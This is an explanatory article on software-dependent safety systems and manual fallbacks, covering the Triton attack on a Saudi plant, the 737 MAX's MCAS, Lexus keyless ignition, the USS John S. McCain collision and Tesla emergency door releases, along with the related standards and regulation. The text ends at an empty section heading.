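Refineries and chemical plants generally kept a separate layer of protection called the safety instrumented system. If pressure in a vessel rises too far, for example, the system shuts off the fuel without waiting for an operator. A March 2019 E&E News report compared it to a household circuit breaker.

In older plants the safety controller could be a cabinet of relays, and changing its logic meant rewiring it. With a programmable controller, an engineer writes new logic on a workstation and sends it to the controller over a cable. This makes it easier to adapt the logic when the plant changes, but anyone who takes over the workstation can send new logic too. If the safety system shares a network with the main controls, an intruder who has reached one may be able to reach the other.

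A physical key switch on the controller can prevent this. In the "run" position the controller carries out its program, and in the "program" position it accepts a new one. A remote intruder cannot turn the key. But the switch protects the plant only if somebody turns the key back to "run" after each change and the intruder cannot make the controller ignore the key's position.

In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to attack the safety system of a petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reports that by May 2017 they had come through a badly configured firewall into the company's office network. From there they reached the plant's control network and then an engineering workstation for the safety system.

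The plant had left both barriers open. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites an analysis by the security company Dragos, which found the safety system connected to the operations network and the key in the program position. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in that position. At least six were affected.

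The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* (2022) alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed Triton to stop the plant's safety systems from working while they appeared normal. The intruders could then have caused an accident through the main controls. An investigator told E&E News that the worst case included explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

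The attack failed because the safety controllers shut the plant down. In June 2017 one of them tripped and halted operations. Engineers from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, attributed the trip to a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. On the evening of 4 August, six controllers started a shutdown. Staff in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This time the company called in security specialists, who found the malware. The plant stayed shut for ten days.

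Idaho National Laboratory attributes the August shutdown to a self-check. Each controller runs the same program on several processors and stops the process if their copies do not match. The intruders' changes had caused a mismatch. E&E News's sources believed the intruders had not meant to trigger a shutdown and were waiting for a better moment to attack.

### Removed in one case, reachable in the other

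AECL used the same computer to run the Therac-25 and to check that it was safe, so one bug could defeat both functions. The Saudi plant had separate safety controllers, which would still have worked if a bug or a broken part had disabled the main controls. The plant was therefore much better protected against ordinary accidents than the Therac-25, but its two layers were not independent if an intruder could reach both networks.

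Safety reviewers can easily miss this difference. Asking whether the Therac-25 had a separate protective layer would have revealed the gap. The Saudi plant had such a layer, so a reviewer there would also have had to ask who could change the safety program, from which computers, and what position the key was in at that moment. The key's position can change in a second without any change to the drawings.

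The remedies also differ, because the Therac-25 needed new hardware, while the Saudi plant mostly needed to use the safeguards it already had. Schneider Electric advised customers to isolate the safety network, take the key out of the program position after each change, and lock it away. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position. The alarm helps if someone forgets to turn the key back, but an intruder who controls the screens may be able to hide it.

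The problem is not limited to one manufacturer. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* warns that attackers could repeat this kind of attack on any process safety system. That warning is reasonable for programmable systems but probably goes too far for those built purely from relays, which have no program to replace.

### What current standards require

Neither medical nor industrial standards ban protection that relies on software alone. They make it more demanding to build.

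The main software standard for medical devices is IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The amendment in force, *Medical device software* (2015), sorts software into classes A, B and C by the harm it could contribute to, with C the strictest. MathWorks, an engineering software company, explains that the class depends on the worst situation a malfunction could cause after the manufacturer has taken into account protections outside the software. A hardware interlock can therefore reduce the documentation and testing the software needs. The Therac-25's software would presumably have been in class C, while the Therac-20's might have qualified for a lower class because of its hardware interlocks.

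The standard also tells manufacturers to assume, when they choose the class, that the probability of a software failure is 1. AECL had assumed a probability of four in a billion for one such failure. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, stresses that the standard's assumption applies only to choosing the class and does not predict that the software will fail. The assumption prevents manufacturers from avoiding the stricter rules by inventing a tiny probability. A second edition of the standard may not appear until 2029.

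IEC 61508, the general standard for industry, accepts programmable safety systems, since its full name includes "programmable electronic safety-related systems". The process industry has its own series on safety instrumented systems, IEC 61511, collected in IEC's *Functional safety* (2026). IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of the first part of a third edition of IEC 61508.

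The draft text of IEC 61508 that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment does not cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a safety system. This is not necessarily a gap, because other standards deal with security, but a certificate of compliance with IEC 61508 would not by itself show that a plant could resist an attack like Triton. The draft also allows some classes of AI software in safety systems, one of them only if the developer meets additional requirements.

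### Faults that relays miss

A good argument for programmable safety systems is that they can detect their own faults. A relay whose contacts have welded together may look normal until a technician tests it or an emergency requires it to open. A programmable controller can test its own circuits while the plant runs, compare its processors and report a fault before anyone needs the protection. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, says that the third edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to specify how software will detect and report its own faults, and clarifies how to handle dormant failures in the diagnostics, since a fault detector can also fail unnoticed.

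Both cases partly support this argument. The Therac-20's fuses protected patients but left no record of the cause, so the bug remained until somebody looked for it. A controller that logged each trip might have exposed it years earlier. At the Saudi plant, a self-check in the safety controllers stopped the attack.

The self-check worked in this case, but a more careful attacker might not trigger it. E&E News reports that glitches in Triton led to its discovery, and *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) says researchers have confirmed in test environments that the malware can do what its makers intended. Comparing processors also misses a malicious change that is identical in all of them, just as comparing two programs misses a mistake they share. A relay system would not have had the self-check, but the intruders would have had no program to rewrite.

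An owner can use both hardware and software safeguards. AECL's final plan included one single-pulse shutdown in software and another in hardware. For process plants, Jeffries and colleagues recommend keeping physical protection such as relief valves alongside the digital layers, and suggest relay-based logic for safety systems because it carries less risk of cyberattack. They also advise that people may have to watch the process and trigger the emergency shutdown by hand if the safety system is not fully working. A manual shutdown works only if the command can reach the equipment without passing through the failed computers.

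## Manual commands that pass through software

A valve's handwheel and a switch that cuts power to a motor are direct controls, because no program can override them. A click on a screen is a request that a program can delay, limit or reject.

One way to tell an independent manual control from one that passes through software is to ask whether the control would still work if every computer in the machine crashed, and whether it would still work if the computers ran normally but acted on false data.

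Requests let software disregard an accidental press or block a command that would damage the machine, and by-wire cars and aircraft depend on requests for almost everything. But the software may also block or reverse a command that somebody needs in an emergency. Manual controls on an airliner, a car and a warship each failed people in this way or a closely related one.

### How MCAS moved the 737's tail

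Pilots of a Boeing 737 raise or lower the nose with two kinds of surface on the tail. The elevators move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. The horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface in front of them, tilts more slowly to trim the aircraft, so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes three ways to tilt the stabilizer.

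| Control | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Thumb switches on the pilots' control wheels | An electric motor that turns a jackscrew, the threaded rod that tilts the stabilizer |
| Flight control computers | The same motor |
| Trim wheels beside the pilots, turned by hand | The jackscrew, through cables |

On the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, the computers used the motor for a new purpose. Boeing had fitted larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher up, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). When the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack, the new engines tended to push the nose up further. In one test manoeuvre the column also became easier to pull at a point where US rules require a smooth change in force. Boeing tried small metal vanes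 on the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. It acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switches. But five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS would push the nose down again if the sensor still gave a high reading. With a faulty sensor, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

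### Why pulling the column no longer stopped the motor

Every 737 has switches that interrupt electric trim when a pilot moves the column the opposite way. If the motor wrongly pushes the nose down, a pilot will naturally pull back, which stops the motor even if the pilot does not know what has gone wrong.

This safeguard would have stopped MCAS, which had to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling it up. Boeing therefore modified the switching unit on the first officer's side so that pulling back did not interrupt the motor while MCAS was active. The column still moved the elevators, but software now determined whether pulling it back also stopped the motor.

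Either pilot could still stop the stabilizer directly by grasping a trim wheel and holding it in place. But the pilot had to recognise that the stabilizer was the problem, and Boeing had made this harder. On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove all mention of the system from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

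According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing had also assumed that pilots would deal with a malfunction within three seconds, even though they did not know that MCAS existed. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this result. One pilot's response in one simulator session doesn't establish a typical reaction time, but it was a good reason to test the assumption on more pilots.

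### The cutout switches

The 737 also has two cutout switches between the pilots, for use when the stabilizer moves by itself. On the MAX they are labelled primary and backup, and either one cuts all power to the trim motor. That stops MCAS but also disables the thumb switches.

On earlier 737s, a crew could disconnect the automatic trim and keep using the thumb switches. The MAX differed, according to the Wikipedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, because both of its cutout switches disabled all electrical control of the stabilizer. To disable MCAS, a MAX crew also had to give up the motor and turn the stabilizer by hand.

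On 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The crew eventually used the cutout switches and flew on with the hand wheel, according to the official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), as quoted by AirInsight. But according to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), the captain did not report the stabilizer's movements or the use of the switches after landing, so the maintenance engineer did not realise how serious the fault was.

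AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that the aircraft took off again the next morning with a different crew, who did not use the cutout switches. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fallback was available on both flights, but the first crew used it only because they had worked out what was happening.

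### The hand wheel on flight 302

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cutout switches. Their 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and the left angle-of-attack sensor failed shortly after lift-off. It soon read 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor never went above 15.3. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next. The stabilizer positions below are in units of one degree, and a lower number means the stabilizer pushes the nose further down.

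| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | Flaps come up and MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain uses the thumb switches for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; captain stops it and trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 at the end |
| About 05:40:38 | Crew use the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the motor has no power | 2.3 |
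| 05:41:47 | First officer offers to try the hand wheel, and soon reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| About 05:43:11 | Crew have turned the switches back on and briefly trim up | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts a fourth time, for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | |

The cutout switches worked as designed and stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer. But the stabilizer stayed well below where it had been before MCAS first acted, so the pilots had to hold the nose up with the column. They pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes.

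The first officer tried to move the stabilizer back to 4.6 by hand but gave up after a few seconds because the wheel was too hard to move. Even with little resistance, it would have been slow, taking about 35 turns of the wheel at about 15 per degree.

The jackscrew was hard to move partly because the aircraft was flying faster than 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, and the force of the air on the tail increases steeply with speed. The pilots were also pulling on the column, which raised the elevators and put more load on the jackscrew. They could not let go because the nose would have dropped.

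In an old technique for this, pilots ease off the column, turn the wheel while the load is lower, pull the nose up again, and repeat. A pilots' forum thread, *Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots* (2019), summarises an Aviation Week article about a crew who tried it in a simulator at 250 knots with the stabilizer at 2 degrees. They could not turn the wheel until they used the technique, and they then lost 8,000 feet before recovering. Flight 302 was only about 6,200 feet above the airport when its crew turned the switches back on. The thread is a second-hand account of one test, but FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737 Max manual trim difficulties* also reports scenarios in which pilots struggled to trim by hand or could not do it.

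The crew presumably restored power because only the motor was strong enough to move the stabilizer. The older switches would have let them use the motor without MCAS, but on the MAX, restoring power reactivated both. Ten seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down, and all 157 people on board died.

### The dispute over the crew's part

Other investigators thought the Ethiopian report included too little about the pilots. According to the news service AIN (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the forces would have stayed controllable, even after the cutout, if the crew had first used the thumb switches properly. Boeing had told crews to trim this way in a bulletin issued after the Lion Air crash. The French investigators also pointed to the speed. The captain did not reduce thrust, and the forces on both the column and the wheel became unmanageable, according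 to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. The engines stayed near take-off power throughout, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*.

This criticism is probably right about the physics, but it does little to defend the design. It means the crew could use the hand wheel only if they had already trimmed with the motor and kept the speed down. They would have had to do both within 38 seconds of the first MCAS movement, while a stall warning shook the captain's column and the instruments disagreed. French investigators also blamed the airline for distributing the bulletin through a tablet system that could not check whether pilots had understood it.

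Boeing changed the software before the MAX returned to service. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer so far that the pilots cannot override it with the column. These changes remove most of the need for the hand wheel after an MCAS fault, but the wheel is no easier to turn if something else drives the stabilizer too far.

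### The Lexus start button

In older cars, turning the key off opened a switch in the ignition circuit, which stopped the engine directly. Many newer cars instead have a button that sends a request to a computer.

On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, a California Highway Patrol officer, was driving a Lexus ES350 near San Diego when it sped out of control and crashed, killing him and three members of his family. A dealer had lent him the car. Toyota, which owns Lexus, said early evidence suggested that an all-weather floor mat from a different Lexus model had trapped the accelerator. The Los Angeles Times' *Fatal Toyota crash detailed* reports that a federal inspection found the mat unsecured.

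Pressing the ES350's accelerator was itself a request, because the pedal sent an electrical signal to a computer that opened the throttle. The computer does not seem to have malfunctioned. It received a signal for full power and provided it, and could not distinguish a foot pressing the pedal from a mat holding it down.

Saylor still had the brakes, which worked by hydraulic pressure and did not depend on software. The inspectors found discoloured rotors and other signs of long, heavy braking against a 272-horsepower engine. Like many cars, the Lexus used vacuum from the engine to multiply the force of the driver's foot. An engine produces little vacuum at full throttle, so each press of the brake pedal uses up a limited reserve. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described this problem in the same model in 2007. The brakes were therefore not independent of the throttle, because a stuck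 throttle both drove the car forward and took away the vacuum assistance the driver needed to stop it.

The button was also hard to use. When the car was stationary, a short press turned the engine off. When it was moving, the driver had to hold the button for three seconds, in which time a car travelling at 160 kilometres an hour covers about 130 metres. Nothing on the dashboard told drivers to hold the button, and some had already told NHTSA that they had pressed it and the engine had kept running.

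The delay was meant to stop a passenger's elbow from accidentally turning off the engine on a motorway. But a frightened driver is likely to jab at the button, and the computer ignored short presses. Toyota later told Lexus owners to press the button firmly for at least three seconds and not to tap it. It also warned that turning off the engine would remove the power assistance for steering and brakes. The old key was also risky, because pulling it out would lock the steering wheel.

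Shifting into neutral would have disconnected the engine from the wheels, even if the driver never touched the button. Each of these methods required the driver to remember it at high speed, and Saylor was driving a borrowed car.

### The inquiry into Toyota's electronics

Toyota warned in 2009 that floor mats could trap the accelerator in an estimated 3.8 million vehicles. A second defect, a pedal that could stick, brought its US recalls to nearly 8 million vehicles, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed on Toyota*. Many owners suspected that the electronic throttle was also to blame, and Congress asked for an investigation.

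NHTSA brought in NASA engineers to examine the electronics. It also reviewed consumer complaints, warranty records and crash investigations, according to the National Academies. In February 2011, NASA's lead engineer, Michael Kirsch, said the team had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations, Auto Rental News reported. The two mechanical defects remained the only known causes. Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, went further and announced that there was no electronic cause.

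LaHood's statement was stronger than the evidence, because failing to find a fault in complex software does not prove that none exists. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that investigates product safety, objected that NASA had mostly studied one scenario, in which the throttle opened wide, the brakes seemed not to work and the car stored no fault code. It also complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how the agencies reached their conclusions.

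The dispute continued in court in Bookout v. Toyota, an Oklahoma case about a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. The software engineer Michael Barr testified that part of the throttle program could stop running and leave the driver unable to close the throttle. The jury found Toyota liable in October 2013, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

The verdict and NASA's finding can be reconciled. NASA's engineers looked for evidence that electronics had caused the reported accelerations. Barr argued that the software could fail dangerously, and a civil jury only had to find it more likely than not that this had happened in one car. The floor mat is still enough to explain the Saylor crash.

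The main remedy was more software, a brake override that closes the throttle when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is also down. In 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation said that NHTSA was considering rules to require brake override and to make keyless ignition work the same way in every car. Brake override works well for a trapped pedal, because the computer still works and only needs to give the brake priority. It may be useless against the fault Barr described if it runs on the computer that has failed.

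### Steering on the USS John S. McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore early on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. About three minutes before the collision, the crew believed they had lost steering, but the steering never failed.

Sailors on the bridge operated the rudder and engines through touch screens at several stations, and could transfer either function from one station to another. The NTSB and news reports on its investigation give this sequence:

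1. The commanding officer had one sailor steering at the helm, and decided to move control of the engines to a second sailor at the station beside it, the lee helm.
2. While making the change, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm too.
3. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering.
4. The two engine throttles no longer matched, so the propellers pushed unevenly and helped to turn the ship.
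5. Sailors in after steering, a compartment near the rudders with its own controls, briefly turned the rudder to port.
6. The ship crossed the tanker's path.

The system was in what the Navy called backup manual mode. According to The Maritime Executive, this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering, so one station could take control without the other's agreement.

After steering, a station separate from the bridge, was a real fallback that could move the rudder. But using it made the situation worse, because the sailors there were responding to a failure that had not happened, and their turn to port added to the effect of uneven thrust from the propellers. The second station didn't help because the crew had misunderstood which station was in control.

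Early accounts emphasised the sailors' mistake. The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017), which covered the Navy's own investigation, attributed the collision largely to confusion over who had the helm. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the sailors' errors more likely, and that the written instructions did not explain how to transfer control between stations (findings reprinted in PassageMaker).

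The touch screens were therefore only part of the cause of the collision. gCaptain points out that the system had run for years without a major incident, because sailors found ways to cope with it. Better training might have prevented this collision, even with the same screens.

The NTSB asked for such training in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. It also recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, so that crews would normally keep the safeguard. After complaints from crews, the US Navy said in August 2019 it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

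The new throttles still send electrical signals to the engine controls, so they are not direct controls in the way a handwheel is. They help because a sailor can see and feel where each lever is, which makes a mismatch between two levers easier to notice than two different numbers on a screen.

### Final authority and mode confusion

A person has final authority over a machine if their command prevails when it conflicts with the software's, and continues to prevail until they change it. The thumb switches on the original 737 MAX met only the first condition. They always overrode MCAS, so Boeing could truthfully say that pilots were able to override it. But each override expired after five seconds, so a pilot with a faulty sensor had to keep repeating it.

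Mode confusion occurs when people think a machine is in one mode while it is in another, and so expect a control to do something it won't. In principle, the helmsman on the McCain had full authority to steer, but was at the wrong station to do so.

| | 737 MAX | Lexus ES350 | USS John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose command prevailed | The pilots', until five seconds after they released the thumb switches | The computer's, until the driver had held the button for three seconds | That of whichever station had the steering |
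| What people lost by switching off or bypassing the automatic system | Electric trim | Power assistance for brakes and steering, when the engine stopped | A safeguard against accidental transfers |
| What made the mode hard to recognise | The original manual did not mention MCAS | The dashboard did not mention the three-second rule | An accidental transfer looked like a steering failure |

Some of the losses in the middle row were easier to avoid than others. The Lexus brakes got their vacuum from the engine, so stopping the engine was bound to reduce the driver's braking assistance unless Toyota added another vacuum source. The 737's loss came from its wiring, and older models had avoided it. It is less certain that the older switches would have saved flight 302, because the crew would have had to choose the right one under great pressure.

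A warning light can remedy mode confusion only if it indicates the right thing. Boeing considered and rejected a light that would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated wrongly. Its main benefit would have been that pilots learned MCAS existed. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was supposed to be standard, but a software error had tied it to an optional display that only about a fifth of airlines bought. Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the display, so the alert did not appear on flight 302 even though the sensor readings differed by 59 degrees.

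The trim wheels were the 737's one indicator that no software error could hide, because they turn whenever the motor moves the stabilizer. Flight 302's cockpit recorder picked up the sound of them turning. But the wheels also turn in normal flight, when another automatic function makes small trim adjustments at low speed, so a pilot could see them moving and not know that anything was wrong.

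## Emergency releases that people cannot find in time

Shifting into neutral would probably have let Mark Saylor stop the Lexus, but a control that works is no use to somebody who doesn't think of it in time. How much time a person has depends on the emergency. A fallback is reachable if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to find + time to operate < time until harm

Noticing means realising that something is wrong. Diagnosing means working out that the normal control has failed and another is needed. The condition amounts to a time limit, and a fallback can take too long to use even if every part of it works.

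Suppose a woman is in the front passenger seat of a friend's electric car when it hits a wall. The crash cuts the power, so the button that normally opens her door doesn't work. The crash also starts a fire, and she has 60 seconds before the smoke overcomes her. A mechanical lever on the door would open it, but nobody has told her about the lever. The times below, in seconds, are invented.

| Step | Driver who has used the lever before | Passenger, unlabelled lever | Passenger, labelled lever |
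|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fire and decide to get out | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Realise that the button is dead | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Find the lever | 2 | 45 | 8 |
| Pull it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 73 | 36 |

If the lever is unlabelled, the passenger runs out of time even though a working release is within reach. A label saves her 37 seconds, compared with the one second that a smoother lever might save.

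The steps also affect each other. As smoke builds up, a small lever becomes harder to see, so every second she spends pressing the dead button can lengthen the search. Designers also have to plan for people who are slower than average, such as a child or somebody with concussion.

### The electronic latch and the lever

In an older car, pulling the door handle moves a rod or cable that releases the latch. With an electronic latch, according to Electrek, the person presses a button or touches a sensor, and an actuator releases the door. Electronic latches allow frameless windows and smoother aerodynamics.

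The actuator runs on the car's low-voltage supply, usually a 12-volt battery separate from the large battery that drives the wheels, so the doors can fail to open even when the car has plenty of charge for driving. The low-voltage supply can fail in a crash or while the car is parked. NHTSA opened an investigation into some Tesla Model Y cars in September 2025 after reports of children stuck inside when the 12-volt battery died, according to Hull (2025), in *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles*.

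Tesla pioneered doors with electric latches, but Carscoops reports that Rivian, GM, Ford, BMW, Hyundai and others also use them, and that some companies hide the manual releases under trim panels or barely label them.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed an investigation by the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, describes the door controls on the 2022 Tesla Model 3. People normally open a front door from inside by pressing a button at the top of the door handle. To use the mechanical release, they pull up a separate lever in front of the window switches. The lever releases the latch without electricity, so it doesn't depend on the normal control if the power fails.

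The owner's manual cautions drivers to use the lever only if the car has no power or when otherwise necessary. An owner who follows this advice never practises using the lever, and even a regular passenger may never have seen anyone touch it.

Hull writes that, according to Bloomberg, people at Tesla told Elon Musk about possible safety problems while the company was developing the Model 3. Musk insisted on electric doors, with manual releases in case the power failed. Tesla therefore planned for a power failure, but seems to have paid less attention to how long a stranger would take to find the releases.

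### Fifteen deaths and one complaint

A Bloomberg investigation published in December 2025 counted at least 15 deaths over the previous decade in a dozen incidents where a Tesla crashed and caught fire and occupants or rescuers could not open the doors. In several cases, people survived the impact of a high-speed crash and then died or were seriously injured in the fire, according to Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026).

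The count doesn't show how many of the 15 would have lived if the doors had opened. Some may have been too badly hurt to move, and a crash can jam a door that has an ordinary latch. Bloomberg's figure also has no comparison group of burning cars with mechanical handles. It includes cases in which rescuers could not get in, so a better inside lever would not have helped everyone.

Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, asked NHTSA to investigate the emergency releases in the 2022 Model 3. After a head-on collision in 2023, Clouse's car lost power and caught fire. The front seats had a mechanical release lever, but Clouse did not know where it was. Clouse climbed into the back, which had no mechanical release, and kicked out a rear window while the interior burned.

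By March 2026, NHTSA had found one matching complaint among about 179,000 cars, and it concerned Clouse's car. The agency denied the petition on 22 July, concluding that further investigation was unlikely to find a safety defect and that new rules were a better way to deal with the issue (NHTSA, 2026).

The decision has a reasonable basis. The front doors have mechanical releases, which the manual explains with a picture in a section on emergencies. The federal standard for door locks and latches has no rule on where to put the lever or how to label it, so Tesla could not have broken one. But NHTSA acknowledged that a concealed or hard-to-find release could trap people in a fire and lead to severe injury or death, and it did not conclude that the design was safe.

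The low number of complaints is weaker evidence, because people who die in burning cars cannot file complaints, and their relatives may never learn whether the doors failed, particularly if the fire destroyed the evidence. NHTSA counted complaints about one model year, while Bloomberg looked at Teslas in general over ten years, so both figures can be correct. A better point in Tesla's favour is that NHTSA's document lists no matching reports of deaths or injuries from the manufacturer. Such reports don't depend on a victim's complaint, though somebody still has to connect the death with the door.

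Dividing complaints by cars also gives the wrong rate, because nearly all of those 179,000 cars will never crash, burn and lose power with a conscious person inside. If, hypothetically, 20 of them had done so, Clouse's case alone would mean that the release failed in at least one of those 20 emergencies.

### The back seats

The rear doors of a 2022 Model 3 have no mechanical release. If the electronic release fails, a back-seat passenger has to climb forward to a front door, break a window, or wait for somebody to let her out.

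Other accounts describe releases that exist but are hidden. According to *Congressional SAFE Exit Act Could Make Electric Door Handles Safer*, Tesla puts them behind speaker grilles and on seamless interior panels. This need not contradict NHTSA, because the article describes Tesla's cars in general and the agency examined one model year of one model. The instruction NHTSA quotes from the 2022 owner's manual mentions only the lever in front of the window switches. The variation is itself a problem for passengers, since knowing where the release is in one Tesla may not help them find it in another.

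Rescuers also have limited time to open a door. They may be unable to reach the inside lever, and a flush exterior handle may need power to work. Michigan Public (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating exterior handles that failed to open on the 2021 Model Y and an electronic or battery problem involving door handles on the Dodge Journey. It also reports that the agency has influenced recalls of Ford and Fisker vehicles over electronic handles.

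### China's recall and its new standard

Chinese regulators treated emergency releases that were hard to find as a defect. In August 2026, Tesla and eight other carmakers announced recalls of about 4.3 million vehicles, China's largest car recall, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026). Tesla accounted for 2.98 million of them. Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026), citing the regulator's statement, reported that the inside releases worked but were similar in colour to the surrounding trim. People might therefore not spot them after a crash that cut the low-voltage supply. NHTSA said no carmaker had notified it of plans for a similar recall in the United States.

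The companies are adding warning labels, and most are also changing software. Tesla's update lowers the windows automatically after a severe collision. This could help a great deal, because occupants would not have to search for a release and rescuers could reach inside. In October 2025, Chinese state media reported that the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 died after a crash and fire because passers-by could not open the doors. A label inside the car would have done little to help that driver.

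But window motors need electricity too. The software presumably has to act before the power fails, so a crash that cuts the power immediately could disable both the doors and the windows. Popa (2026), in *China is recalling millions of EVs*, calls the recall a temporary measure until a new standard changes the hardware.

That standard, GB 48001-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a mechanical release inside and outside every door except the tailgate. *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (Li, 2026) reports that newly approved models must comply fully by the start of 2028 and already approved models by the start of 2029.

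Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* lists several of the standard's requirements that make the inside handle quicker to find. The handle must be visible, unobstructed, and on the door or within 300 millimetres of its edge. It needs a permanent, high-contrast symbol measuring at least 10 by 7 millimetres. People must be able to open the door without tools, by performing one mechanical operation once or repeatedly. Cars with electric latches must meet this requirement both with the power off and after a crash.

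Gasgoo also cites Chinese data in which accidents attributed to door-handle malfunctions rose by 47% in 2024, with hidden handles responsible for 82%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of accidents or the share of cars that have hidden handles. A stronger argument for the standard is that a door that needs electricity to open will not open without it.

### The October 2026 draft

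China's industry ministry proposed further rules on 10 October 2026 and is taking public comment until 10 November. The draft would ban fully hidden door handles and require physical controls for key functions such as lights and wipers, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026). The government does not oppose all electronic control, since it accepts steering without a mechanical link.

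According to Potter's *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles*, recessed handles could remain if they work mechanically and leave a space of about 6 by 2 centimetres for a hand. Carmakers would have until 1 July 2027 to file technical documents for the innovative designs on models that already have approval. They would have to halt production of a model and recall it only if they missed that deadline and the model proved to be a safety hazard.

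The physical controls would mainly help by being easier to find. A driver whose windscreen is suddenly covered in mud can reach for a stalk without looking, but may have to search a touchscreen for the wiper menu. However, the stalk may still send its signal to a computer, as the destroyers' new throttles do, so the wipers could fail if the software does.

### The American bill and rulemaking

When NHTSA denied Clouse's petition, it granted another one, from a Californian engineer who wanted every car to have "a robust and obvious door egress system". Granting a petition means the agency starts gathering evidence and public comments, but it doesn't commit the agency to a new rule.

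The petition asks that all cars sold from January 2030 have releases that are obvious and work after a complete electrical failure. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety thinks NHTSA is unlikely to meet that date and notes that other vehicle-safety rules have taken up to 15 years (Kovac, 2026, *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*).

U.S. Congress' *SAFE Exit Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Rep. Robin Kelly, would give the transport secretary two years to issue a final rule with performance and labelling requirements for cars with electronic latches. Its stated purpose is a manual release that allows "timely exit" whichever electrical system has failed. "Timely" is the right criterion, but regulators would still have to choose a way to measure it, such as how long people who have never seen the car take to get out of it in the dark.

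A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February 2026. TTNews' *House Panel Advances Bill on Electric Car Door Safety* reports that some lawmakers supported its goals but wanted safety experts to have more freedom in setting the technical standard. Their concern is sensible, because a law that specified today's levers in detail could block better handles. The full House Committee on Energy and Commerce advanced legislation with the same aim in May, but by late July neither chamber had passed it.

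### One handle for both releases

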